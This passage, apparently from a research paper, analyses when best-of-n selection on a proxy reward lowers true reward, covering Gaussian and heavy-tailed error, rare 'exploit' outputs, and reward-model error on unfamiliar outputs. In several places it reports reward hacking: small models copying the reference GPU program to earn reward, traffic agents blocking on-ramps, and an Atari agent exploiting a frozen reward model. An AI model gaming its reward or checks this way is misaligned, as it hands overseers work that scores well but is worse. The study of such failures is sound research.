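Even if B(n) never falls, it can level off below the maximum true reward. Suppose half the answers are correct and worth 1, the others are worth 0, and the error is Laplace with scale 1. Any answer with a proxy reward above 1 then has a 73 percent probability of being correct, however high its proxy reward is. With more draws, B(n) approaches 0.73 but never exceeds it. If the error were Gaussian, the probability would approach 100 percent as the proxy reward increased.

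A plateau like this is easy to mistake for a decline. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 with Laplace error at six levels of correlation. In five of the six, the measured curve peaked before n = 512 or had levelled off by then, but no drop was statistically clear. Their theorem rules out a true interior peak, so they attribute the apparent peaks to sampling noise.

Gui and colleagues also prove a converse. If an independent error has a density that is not log-concave, G falls somewhere for some true reward with only two possible values. Light tails are therefore not enough to prevent a decline. For example, let the true reward be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the proxy's error be 3 with probability 10 percent and 0 otherwise, plus a tiny amount of Gaussian noise. This error is independent of the true reward and its tails are as light as a Gaussian's, but its density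 has two bumps, so it is not log-concave. Scores cluster around 0, 1, 3 and 4, which gives the same four groups as in the earlier table and the same decline between n = 4 and n = 13.

Error that is independent of the true reward can cancel the gain from selection, but it cannot push the expected true reward below its starting value, even if it is heavy-tailed. With independent error, better answers are at least as likely as worse ones to pass any threshold on the proxy, so the answers that pass are at least as good on average as a random draw. The same is true of the best-of-n winner, because best-of-n is equivalent to using a threshold chosen at random. The fall to 0.09 in the example with Q(u) = u − u^100 therefore requires an error that depends on the true reward.

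### Gaussian true reward and any independent error

Suppose instead that the true reward is Gaussian and the independent error can have any distribution. The curve G then depends only on the density of the proxy rewards, p_U:

G(s) = μ_V − σ_V²·(d/ds) log p_U(s).

This is a version of Tweedie's formula, a standard tool for estimating a quantity from a noisy measurement. *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) presents the usual form, in which the noise is Gaussian and the quantity of interest can have any distribution. Here the roles are reversed. Datta and Polson (2025), in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula*, give the reversed version and credit it to a 1991 paper by Polson. (They also note that the name is probably unfair to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, whose version of the formula appeared in a paper by Dyson in 1926.)

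The proof takes one differentiation. The density of U at s adds up, over all possible errors x, the density of x times the normal density of V at s − x. Differentiating that normal density with respect to s multiplies it by −(v − μ_V)/σ_V², where v = s − x is the true reward. Averaging over everything that could have produced the score s gives

p_U′(s) / p_U(s) = −(G(s) − μ_V)/σ_V²,

which rearranges to the formula.

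So G never falls if and only if the slope of log p_U never rises, i.e. the proxy's density is log-concave. Outputs have above-average true reward where the histogram of proxy rewards slopes down, and below-average true reward where it slopes up. Because the Gaussian V is log-concave, the average error never falls as the proxy reward rises, so G rises by at most one point for each extra point of proxy reward.

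The formula can't be used as a test on proxy scores alone, though they are easy to collect and need no human labels, because the result depends on which part of the proxy reward is Gaussian. Suppose the histogram of proxy rewards has a large bump around 0 and a small one around 6, containing a tenth of the outputs. The true reward could be standard normal, with an error that is 6 for a tenth of the outputs and 0 for the rest. Then G drops from 2.0 at a proxy reward of 2 to −1.9 at a proxy reward of 4, and outputs in the upper bump are no better than average. Or the true reward could be 6 for a tenth of the outputs and 0 for the rest, with standard normal error. Then G rises from about 0 to 5.9 over the same range, and the upper bump contains all the good outputs. The proxy histogram is identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires labels for the true reward.

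A common way to fit a smooth curve to the histogram is to approximate log p_U by a polynomial, which causes a subtler problem. Datta and Polson prove that if the polynomial has degree three or more, no independent error could have produced it, and that degree two requires a Gaussian error. So in this setting G can be a polynomial only if it is the straight line of the jointly Gaussian case. A fitted polynomial may be a useful approximation over the range of the data, but extending it to higher scores is not safe.

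### Transformed rewards and heavy tails

The result can still hold when the reward histograms are not Gaussian. If two rewards are jointly Gaussian with positive correlation, an increasing function can be applied to either one without causing a decline. Transforming the proxy leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same outputs. Transforming the true reward changes the shape of Q, but Q still increases. At a higher proxy reward, the original V has the same bell curve shifted upward, so the average of any increasing function of V is also higher.

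For example, the transformation could compress high values of V and stretch low ones. The true reward would then have a long tail of bad answers, as in the distributions that Aouad and colleagues plotted, but it would still rise at every n.

The transformation can even reduce the true reward to pass or fail. For example, if ρ = 0.7 and an answer passes when V is in its top 20 percent, the winner passes about 61 percent of the time at n = 10 and about 88 percent at n = 100.

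Heavy tails don't necessarily cause a decline either, if the two rewards share them. *Elliptical* distributions have contours of equal density that are ellipses of the same shape, centered on the same point. The bivariate Student-t is a heavy-tailed example. It can be generated by drawing a jointly Gaussian pair centered at zero and multiplying both values by the same random factor, which is occasionally very large. For every value of the factor, the average of V given U lies on the same line through the origin, so it still lies on that line after averaging over the factor. G is therefore exactly linear, as in the Gaussian case, and best-of-n keeps raising the expected true reward if ρ is positive.

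In this example, ε is uncorrelated with the proxy reward but not independent of it. *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution* (2016) shows that the true rewards at a given score follow a Student-t distribution, which spreads out as the score moves away from the center. The average true reward can therefore rise steadily without the Gaussian model's constant scatter.

The growing scatter does matter to a developer who cares about more than the average, such as one who considers any true reward below −2 unacceptable. With 3 degrees of freedom, ρ = 0.7, and a scale parameter of 1 for both rewards, about 1 percent of outputs with a proxy reward of 1 are unacceptable. At a proxy reward of 10, which is roughly the top thousandth of outputs, 3.4 percent are unacceptable, although the average true reward is ten times as high. If the true reward measured only whether an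 output was acceptable, selecting hard enough on this proxy would lower its average. The guarantee for elliptical distributions therefore depends on how the true reward is measured, while the guarantees for log-concave independent error and for jointly Gaussian rewards do not.

### The weak guarantee from correlation alone

Developers often know the correlation between a proxy and the true reward but not the shape of Q. Correlation alone guarantees very little at large n.

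Put the proxy reward on a standard normal scale and call it Z. This costs little generality, since any proxy with continuous scores can be rescaled this way without changing its ranking, as long as the developer measures ρ after rescaling. Measure the true reward in standard deviations from its mean and split it as before:

(V − μ_V)/σ_V = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²)·W,

where W has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with Z. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u by L = n·u^(n−1). Its gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is therefore

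ρ·m_n + √(1 − ρ²)·E[L·W].

In the Gaussian model, the second term is zero because W is independent of Z. Without independence, W could be very low where L is high.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how bad this can get. It states that the average of a product is never larger in size than the square root of the product of the two mean squares. Since W averages zero and is uncorrelated with Z, subtracting 1 + m_n·Z from L leaves E[L·W] unchanged. What remains of L has a mean square of χ_n² − m_n², where

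χ_n² = E[(L − 1)²] = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

This is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how unevenly selection changes the probabilities of outputs. The gain is therefore at least

ρ·m_n − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ_n² − m_n²),

and it is certain to be positive only if

ρ > √(1 − m_n²/χ_n²).

No better guarantee is possible from ρ alone, because for each n some true reward has a gain exactly equal to the bound. This reward follows the proxy over most of the ranking and drops sharply at the top.

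Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the same bound for reinforcement learning, where it applies to any change in the model's behavior. It sharpens an earlier bound by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, which in the notation used here is

(1/ρ)·(m_n − √(1 − ρ²)·χ_n).

Both bounds become positive at the same ρ, but the earlier one guarantees a smaller gain. The table compares them with the Gaussian gain for ρ = 0.7, in units of σ_V.

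| n | ρ needed to be sure of a gain | Gaussian gain | Guaranteed by Liu and colleagues | Guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 1.76 | −2.93 | −3.58 |

A developer who knew only that ρ = 0.7 would get the best guarantee by drawing three outputs. At n = 100, the same correlation is compatible with a gain of 1.76 standard deviations and with a loss of 2.93. The guarantee weakens quickly because χ_n² grows roughly in proportion to n, while m_n barely increases. Correlation is an average over all outputs, so the top 1 percent have only a modest influence on it, even though most best-of-100 winners come from that group.

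The example with Q(u) = u − u^100 is close to the worst case. If every output's true reward equals Q(u), the correlation between the true reward and the rescaled proxy is 0.92, just under the 0.93 needed at n = 100, and best-of-100 doesn't improve the true reward.

Real proxies can also be positively correlated with the true reward and still produce a bad outcome when optimized. Laidlaw and colleagues studied five settings in which the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under the original behavior. In all five, unrestricted training on the proxy left the true reward lower than before training. One setting was a traffic simulator in which the proxy was average speed and the true reward was shorter commutes. Cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block highway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone else waited.

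The proposed remedy is to penalize the chi-squared divergence from the original behavior during training. Developers usually penalize the KL divergence, which increases much more slowly when training makes a rare output very common. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 but a chi-squared divergence of 49. In the language-model setting, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the original model scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2. At the best penalty strength, training scored 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the chi-squared penalty, so most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all.

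Both bounds require that the original model could have produced every output of the trained one. Best-of-n always satisfies this, since its candidates come from the original model. Training may lead to outputs that the original model could never have produced, and the correlation does not limit how bad those outputs can be.

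## Mixtures: a small group of outputs that fool the proxy

A proxy can be close to Gaussian on almost every output and still cause true reward to decline if a small group of outputs has very high proxy rewards and low true rewards. We call these outputs *exploits*. For example, *Kevin* (2025) describes early experiments in which small language models trained to write GPU programs often just copied the reference program, sometimes wrapping it in error-handling code, and still earned reward.

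When exploits are rare, a single draw seldom produces one, but best-of-n returns them far more often because it selects the draw with the highest proxy score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how, once n is large enough, best-of-n returns atypical responses, on which the reward model fails because of spurious correlations and gaps in its training data.

### One exploit in a thousand outputs

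Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of a model's outputs for some prompt are ordinary, with standard normal U and V and a correlation of 0.7. The rest are exploits, whose proxy and true rewards are independent and normal with variance 1. Their proxy reward has mean 4, and their true reward has mean −2. Each group is jointly Gaussian, but the mixture is not.

At a proxy reward of s, ordinary outputs have an average true reward of 0.7s and exploits have an average of −2. The conditional mean curve is the weighted average of the two. If w(s) is the share of exploits among outputs that score s, then

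G(s) = (1 − w(s))·0.7s + w(s)·(−2).

The weight depends on s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output scoring s is an exploit are the overall odds, 0.001/0.999, times the ratio of the two bell curves at s. The squared terms in the exponents cancel, which leaves

w(s)/(1 − w(s)) ≈ 0.001·exp(4s − 8).

Each extra point of proxy reward multiplies these odds by about 55.

| Proxy reward s | Share of exploits | Average true reward G(s) |
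|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 percent | 1.40 |
| 2.5 | 0.7 percent | 1.72 |
| 3 | 5.2 percent | 1.89 |
| 3.5 | 29 percent | 1.17 |
| 4 | 75 percent | −0.80 |
| 5 | 99.4 percent | −1.97 |

Neither group has a falling curve of its own. G falls because a higher score makes it more likely that the output is an exploit. Differentiating G gives

G′(s) = (1 − w)·[0.7 − 4w·(0.7s + 2)].

The 0.7 is the slope among ordinary outputs. The other term is the loss from the growing share of exploits. Each exploit's true reward is 0.7s + 2 lower than that of an ordinary output with the same score. The two terms balance at s = 2.95, so the curve turns down there, even though only 4.3 percent of outputs at that score are exploits.

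The next table shows what this does to best-of-n.

| n | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Expected true reward | Expected true reward without exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 percent | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 9 percent | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| 300 | 23 percent | 1.12 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 53 percent | 0.01 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 99 percent | −1.95 | 2.70 |

The expected true reward peaks at 1.44 near n = 80. By n = 1,000 the whole gain is gone, and by n = 10,000 the winner is nearly always an exploit.

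The peak comes surprisingly early, at about n = 80, when about 92 percent of samples still contain no exploit. Without exploits, the 81st draw would add only about 0.003 to the expected true reward. But the draw has a one in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, which would usually be selected and lower the true reward by nearly 4 points. The expected loss is therefore about as large as the expected gain.

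Rarer exploits delay the decline but don't prevent it. If one output in 1,000 is an exploit, exploits make up half of the outputs at a proxy reward of 3.7. If one in a million is, they make up half at 5.5, and G still falls.

The decline can be temporary. If the average true reward of exploits rose with their proxy reward, as −2 + 0.7(U − 4), G would dip and then rise again, 4.8 points below the line for ordinary outputs. Best-of-n would also recover, but it would take more than a billion draws to get back to 1.44.

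### A decline with five possible outputs

The same thing can happen without bell curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes an example with only five outputs, so we can calculate every value exactly.

| Output | Share of draws | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50 percent | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30 percent | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16 percent | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5 percent | 0.92 | 0.40 |
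| e | 0.5 percent | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The proxy is good on a, b and c, which make up 96 percent of draws, but it puts d and e at the top. An output wins if no draw outscores it and at least one draw produces it. For c, the probability is 0.96^n − 0.80^n, because all n draws must come from a, b and c, but not all from a and b. Weighting each output's true reward by its probability of winning gives the expected true reward:

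B(n) = 0.1 + 0.3·0.995^n + 0.5·0.96^n − 0.4·0.8^n − 0.5·0.5^n.

The winner's average true reward rises from 0.31 for a single draw to 0.68 at n = 8, then falls to 0.50 at n = 30 and 0.29 at n = 100. By about n = 90, the winner is worse on average than a single random draw. As n grows further, the average approaches 0.10, the true reward of e.

The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.93. A developer who saw only that figure would probably expect the proxy to remain reliable for far more than eight draws.

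### Why small samples hide the group

In the example with one exploit in 1,000, the exploits reduce the overall correlation from 0.70 to about 0.68. A developer would need over 4,000 labeled outputs to tell these two values apart reliably. A sample of 200 labeled outputs has an 82 percent chance of containing no exploits, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Pools of 32 answers, like those Gui and colleagues used, would contain an exploit about 3 percent of the time.

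Proxy rewards cost much less to collect than labels, and the histogram of a large enough sample has about 17 times as many outputs above 4 as a standard normal distribution would predict. But the histogram alone cannot show whether the extra high scorers are exploits or excellent answers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with a pass/fail verifier, such as a set of tests for code. The theorem assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The training record contains the prompts, the responses, the verdicts and everything computed from them, and its distribution is the same whichever accepted responses are really correct. A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often whether or not there are exploits. A programmer can still recognize a response that copies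 the reference program, but only by using information about correctness that the verifier lacks.

Adding judges may not help either, because they can share blind spots. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined about 11,000 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, each assessed by eight language-model judges. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing a single verdict with the majority verdict of nine judge calls raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 51 to 53 percent.

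### A bound on hidden harm

Gui and colleagues put a limit on how much a hidden group can matter at a given n. Suppose that two situations have the same average true reward at every quantile of the proxy reward, except among the top fraction δ of outputs. Best-of-n can give different results only if the winner comes from that top fraction, which has probability 1 − (1 − δ)^n. The two expected true rewards therefore differ by at most

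(highest true reward − lowest true reward)·(1 − (1 − δ)^n),

which is at most the reward range times nδ. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and δ is one in 1,000, the difference is at most 0.03 at n = 32 but could be as large as 0.63 at n = 1,000.

The same limit holds for a rare group that the proxy scores wrongly in any way, with δ replaced by the group's share of outputs. If none of the n draws belongs to the group, the scoring mistake doesn't change the winner. Iyengar derives a similar bound for pass/fail verifiers. False positives lower the chance of submitting a correct answer by at most n times their average rate, so they have little effect when n is small.

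Measuring a best-of-n curve up to a finite n therefore cannot guarantee that the true reward will keep rising, as Gui and colleagues state in a corollary. For any such curve, another possible proxy gives almost the same values over the measured range, but its expected true reward eventually returns to that of a random draw. For example, suppose a developer measures a curve up to n = 1,000 with an accuracy of 0.01, for a true reward between 0 and 1. A group of one in 100,000 outputs could go unnoticed, whatever its true rewards are. Halving the group's share doubles the range of n over which it can go unnoticed.

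The corollary shows only that the curve cannot rule out such a group, not that one exists. A developer who wants to extrapolate therefore needs some other reason to trust the highest scores, such as knowing how the proxy works. Going slightly past the tested range is much less risky than going far past it, because the harm from a rare group grows roughly in proportion to n until most samples contain a member. In the example with one exploit in 1,000, exploits reduce expected true reward by 0.03 points at n = 10, 0.33 at n = 100 and 2.26 at n = 1,000.

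### Exploits that only tie with good answers

An exploit has to outscore good answers to cause a decline in best-of-n. With a pass/fail verifier it can only tie with them. Let a be the probability that a draw is both correct and accepted, and b the probability that it is accepted. Iyengar shows that if the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, and counts it as a failure when there are none, the probability of submitting a correct answer is

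(a/b)·(1 − (1 − b)^n).

This rises with n toward a/b, the share of accepted answers that are correct. More exploits lower that limit, but they never make extra draws harmful.

Training against the same verifier can still reduce the share of correct responses, because training changes how often the model produces exploits. Moya and colleagues track the share of responses that the verifier accepts and the share of accepted responses that are exploits. If acceptance rises from 40 to 60 percent while the exploits' share of accepted responses rises from 10 to 50 percent, the reward rises by half, but correct responses fall from 36 to 30 percent of all responses. In their model, exploits contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training can favor them more strongly as they become more common.

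Exploits being rare before training still gives some protection. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models against verifiers with deliberate flaws, including some that wrongly accepted answers showing a particular behavior. The effect depended mainly on how often the model showed the behavior before training and how well the behavior agreed with the true reward. In the mixture example, these factors correspond to the exploits' share of 0.001 and their average true reward of −2.

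### Differences between prompts

So far, the ordinary outputs and the exploits have been answers to the same prompt. Suppose instead that the exploits all occur on one prompt in 1,000. Every answer to that prompt has a proxy reward around 4 and a true reward around −2, while every answer to the other 999 prompts is ordinary. A scatter plot of all the answers together would look the same as before, with a correlation of 0.68 and a curve that turns down near a proxy reward of 3.

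But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. On the bad prompt, all the candidates are equally bad on average, so the expected true reward is −2 at every n. On the other prompts, it rises with n as in the Gaussian model. The expected true reward averaged over prompts is 1.75 at n = 100 and 2.26 at n = 1,000, compared with 1.43 and 0.01 when the exploits were spread over all the prompts.

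Differences between Gaussian prompts can't cause a decline, since each prompt's gain is proportional to m_n. But a plot that pools prompts can show a decline that best-of-n will never produce, and it can also make a weak proxy look strong. A developer should therefore estimate the correlation and the conditional mean curve within prompts.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) documents the second problem in real data. GPT-5's scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with reference labels, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Most of the variation, 74 percent for the judge and 81 percent for the labels, was between prompts, which cannot help best-of-n choose among answers to the same prompt.

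With the within-prompt correlation, the Gaussian formula predicts that the judge will achieve 27 percent of the gain from perfect selection. With the pooled correlation, it predicts 47 percent. The judge achieved 21 percent. Ties probably explain part of the gap between 27 and 21 percent, since the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both outputs the same score in two-thirds of the compared pairs.

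The gap isn't always this large. Iyengar found that a verifier of software fixes scored the correct fix above the incorrect one in 79 percent of pairs when the two could come from different tasks, and in 75 percent when both came from the same task.

The result about prompts depends on every prompt's gain following the same m_n. Majority voting, which submits the most common answer instead of the one with the highest score, doesn't work this way. Iyengar cites a 2024 result by Chen and colleagues that its accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes increases, depending on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is right 80 percent of the time on half of the questions and 45 percent of the time on the rest. With one vote, its accuracy is 63 percent. With 11 votes it is 68 percent, because accuracy on the easy questions rises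 quickly. With 101 votes it drops to about 58 percent, because the majority answer on the hard questions slowly becomes more likely to be wrong.

Differences between prompts also matter when selection compares answers across prompts, as when developers filter a large pool of answers for training data. In the example with one bad prompt, keeping every answer that scores above 4 would fill 94 percent of the dataset with answers to that prompt. The dataset's average true reward would be −1.7.

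Removing the differences between prompts does not reliably help, because those differences often carry useful information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracted each prompt's average score before keeping the top 30 percent of a pool of answers. This leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged, but for all six main reward models tested, it lowered the average helpfulness of the answers it kept by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Before the subtraction, these models' scores had correctly favored prompts whose answers were better overall.

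## Error variance that grows away from the training data

Exploits lower the true reward because they are bad outputs with high scores. The true reward can also fall when the high scorers come from a group of outputs that is no worse than the rest, if the proxy's errors vary much more within that group. Reward models probably have such errors, because they learn from a limited set of examples and tend to be less accurate on outputs unlike them.

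### Why reward models err more on unfamiliar outputs

Part of the error comes from having too little data. Suppose a reward model were a straight line fitted to labeled answers, with answer length as its only input. Its predictions would have ten times as much sampling variance three standard deviations from the average length as at the average, because a small error in the slope shifts predictions more at lengths farther from the average. More labels would reduce this variance at every length.

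Another part of the error remains no matter how much data there is. Gao and colleagues give an example in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length. Beyond some point, extra length stops helping, but the reward model's score keeps rising. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

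Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) generalize this point in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given unlimited comparisons, a reward model reaches its best possible fit to human preferences on the original language model's answers. Unless the reward model can match those preferences exactly, a different fit would usually be better for the answers the language model gives after training.

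Scoring the same outputs with several reward models shows how large the problem is. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data. Their scores diverged on other data, and the disagreement tended to grow as reinforcement learning changed the language model.

Errors on unfamiliar outputs may also have a nonzero average. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially on harder problems and on solutions by weaker language models. Recalibration brought the average error close to zero.

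However, it is hard to measure how unfamiliar an answer is to a reward model, and distance from the training data can be a poor guide to the variance of the error. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), the language models kept closest to their starting point during training gave answers nearer the center of the reward model's training data, but an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about those answers.

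### How selection reaches unfamiliar outputs

Gao and colleagues use this kind of failure to explain the β term in their fitted law, R = d(α − βd). As selection gets stronger, the selected answers look less like the reward model's training data, and the relation between proxy and true reward weakens. On this account, β is smaller for larger reward models because they are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

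In best-of-n, every candidate comes from the original model, which also generated the answers in the training comparisons, so an answer can be unfamiliar only if it is rare. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 comparisons, or 180,000 answers. A type of answer that makes up one in 60,000 would appear about three times in that data, but best-of-60,000 would have a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one.

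Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-n, which makes an output at most n times more likely. Training changes the probability of every token (a word or part of a word), and these changes multiply. If training doubles the probability of each of the 100 tokens in an answer, the whole answer becomes about 10³⁰ times more likely. Best-of-n would need an infeasible number of draws from the original model to find that answer.

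Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. But a large KL divergence isn't a reliable sign of harm. When they compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n at equal proxy reward rather than equal KL divergence, the true-reward curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a slightly higher true reward.

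*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early example from Atari games, in which an agent was trained from scratch against a trained reward model that was no longer updated. The agent learned to exploit the reward model, so the reward model's score rose while the actual game score fell sharply.

If unfamiliar outputs cause the decline, making the reward model more accurate on them should help. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by periodically retraining the reward model on the existing comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model was likely to produce. This improved the final language model on a summarization task and a chatbot task, which suggests that the shift in outputs was causing some of the decline.

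The shift does not always make a proxy less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which a small language model trained against a calibrated judge for 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, even though the judge had not been calibrated on any of the model's answers. A longer run might still have produced a decline.

### An example with two error variances

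To isolate the effect of unequal variance, suppose the true reward V is standard normal and the error X is independent of V and averages zero. X is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 95 percent of outputs we call familiar, and 3 for the other 5 percent. The unfamiliar outputs are as good on average as the familiar ones, and the proxy doesn't overrate them on average.

Each group is jointly Gaussian, so each has a straight conditional mean curve. By the formula for independent noise, the slope is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for familiar outputs and 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 for unfamiliar ones. If w(s) is the share of unfamiliar outputs among those that score s, then

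G(s) = (1 − w(s))·0.8s + w(s)·0.1s.

The proxy rewards have variance 1.25 in the familiar group and 10 in the unfamiliar group. Comparing the two bell curves at s gives

w(s)/(1 − w(s)) ≈ 0.0186·exp(0.35s²).

| Proxy reward s | Share of unfamiliar outputs | Average true reward G(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 percent | 1.50 |
| 3 | 30 percent | 1.76 |
| 4 | 83 percent | 0.86 |
| 5 | 99 percent | 0.53 |
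| 10 | nearly 100 percent | 1.00 |

A score of 3 is good evidence of a good output, because it probably comes from the familiar group. A score of 5 almost certainly comes from the unfamiliar group, where error makes up most of any high score. G peaks at 1.80 near s = 2.8 and falls until about s = 5. It then rises with a slope of 0.1, because the unfamiliar group is Gaussian. It returns to 1.80 only at s = 18, and only about one output in three billion scores higher than that.

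The next table shows the effect on best-of-n. The last column gives the Gaussian prediction ρσ_V·m_n, using the overall correlation of 0.77.

| n | Winners from the unfamiliar group | Expected true reward | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 percent | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 30 percent | 1.41 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 61 percent | 1.19 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | over 99 percent | 0.72 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100 percent | 0.96 | 2.96 |

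At n = 100, the unfamiliar 5 percent of outputs supply 61 percent of the winners. Errors in this group are as often negative as positive, but selection favors the large positive ones. The expected true reward peaks near n = 30, falls to a low of about 0.70 near n = 700, and then rises slowly, returning to its peak only after about three million draws.

At n = 10 the proxy does slightly better than the Gaussian formula predicts, because most winners still come from the familiar group, where the correlation is 0.89. A pilot that stopped at n = 10 would therefore not reveal any problem.

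The example depends on V keeping the same spread while the error's spread changes. In the elliptical distributions discussed earlier, the two spreads change together and G stays a straight line.

### Error with no largest variance

G recovers in the example because no group is noisier than the unfamiliar one. A third group, rarer and noisier still, would supply the winners at even higher scores, and G would fall again. If the variance has no limit, G may never recover.

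Student-t error, for example, is Gaussian error whose variance differs randomly from one output to the next, with no upper limit. With fewer degrees of freedom, very large variances are more common and the tails are heavier.

If the true reward is Gaussian, the reversed Tweedie formula from earlier gives the curve at high scores. Far out, the slope of the proxy's log density is close to that of the error's, which is about −(ν + 1)/s for ν degrees of freedom. So

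G(s) ≈ μ_V + (ν + 1)σ_V²/s.

With ν = 3 and a standard normal V, the average true reward is about 0.4 at a proxy reward of 10 and 0.04 at 100. As the proxy reward becomes more extreme, it eventually provides almost no information about the true reward.

### The likelihood cost of blaming the error

Gui and colleagues explain in general when extreme scores remain informative. In the earlier case, half the answers are correct and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. To score s, an incorrect answer must have an error of s, but a correct one needs an error of only s − 1. The score is therefore good evidence of correctness only if an error of s is much less likely than an error of s − 1.

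The likelihood cost of a little more error at t is the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls there. With the scale set to 1, this rate is

- t for Gaussian error, so the cost keeps growing
- 1 for Laplace error at any positive t, so the cost stays constant
- (ν + 1)t/(ν + t²) for Student-t error, so the cost eventually shrinks toward zero.

The log odds that the answer is correct equal the log odds before seeing the score plus this quantity added up from s − 1 to s. The table shows the resulting probability for a given proxy reward.

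| Error distribution (scale 1) | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes hold for any true reward with an upper and a lower limit, if the error is independent of it. Let λ be the limit of the cost per point of error as the error grows. As n increases, the expected true reward of best-of-n approaches

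E[V·exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)].

This is the average true reward after reweighting outputs by exp(λV). With Gaussian error, λ is infinite, and best-of-n approaches the maximum true reward. With Laplace error, λ is finite, and the true reward levels off between the average and the maximum. With Student-t error, λ is zero, and the true reward returns to the average of a single random draw. In that case, if best-of-n beats a random draw at any n, its true reward must peak at some finite n.

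Logistic error behaves like Laplace error, while Pareto and log-normal errors behave like Student-t error. However rarely a light-tailed error switches to a Student-t, nearly all the extreme scores come from the heavy-tailed part, so the true reward still returns to its average, though later when the switch is rarer.

### Where the peak falls

With Student-t error, each extra point of error lowers the log density by a growing amount until the error reaches √ν times its scale, and by a shrinking amount after that. Scores much beyond that point become less informative. The share of errors beyond it depends only on ν, so the error's scale should have little effect on the n at which best-of-n peaks. That n is roughly one divided by the share.

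Gui and colleagues compared this estimate with exact calculations for the example in which half the answers are correct, using error scales of 1 and 3.

| Degrees of freedom | Rough estimate of the best n | Exact best n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 26 | 22 to 24 |

So the tails mainly determine where the peak is, and the noise scale mainly determines its height. These peaks are well within the range that developers use.

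The return to average can still require a large n. For large n, the remaining gain over a random draw shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where ν is the error's degrees of freedom. At n = 512 this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. An error with ν = 30 looks nearly Gaussian, and a developer who measures best-of-n only up to 512 would see a rising curve.

### The 162-cell simulation

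Gui and colleagues checked these predictions by simulation. They combined three distributions of the true reward (uniform, pass/fail and Gaussian) with nine kinds of error and six correlations between 0.5 and 0.95, giving 162 combinations. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and measured best-of-n up to n = 512. They counted a decline only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

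When the true reward was uniformly distributed, it declined in 24 of the 54 combinations, namely those with Student-t error of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom the true reward rose throughout, and 10 degrees of freedom was borderline.

A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the drop that followed from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the drop was 0.02.

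Within the tested range, there were 28 declines with a pass/fail true reward and 17 with a Gaussian one. The Gaussian has no maximum, so the highest scores can sometimes go to very good outputs instead of outputs with large errors.

### True rewards without an upper limit

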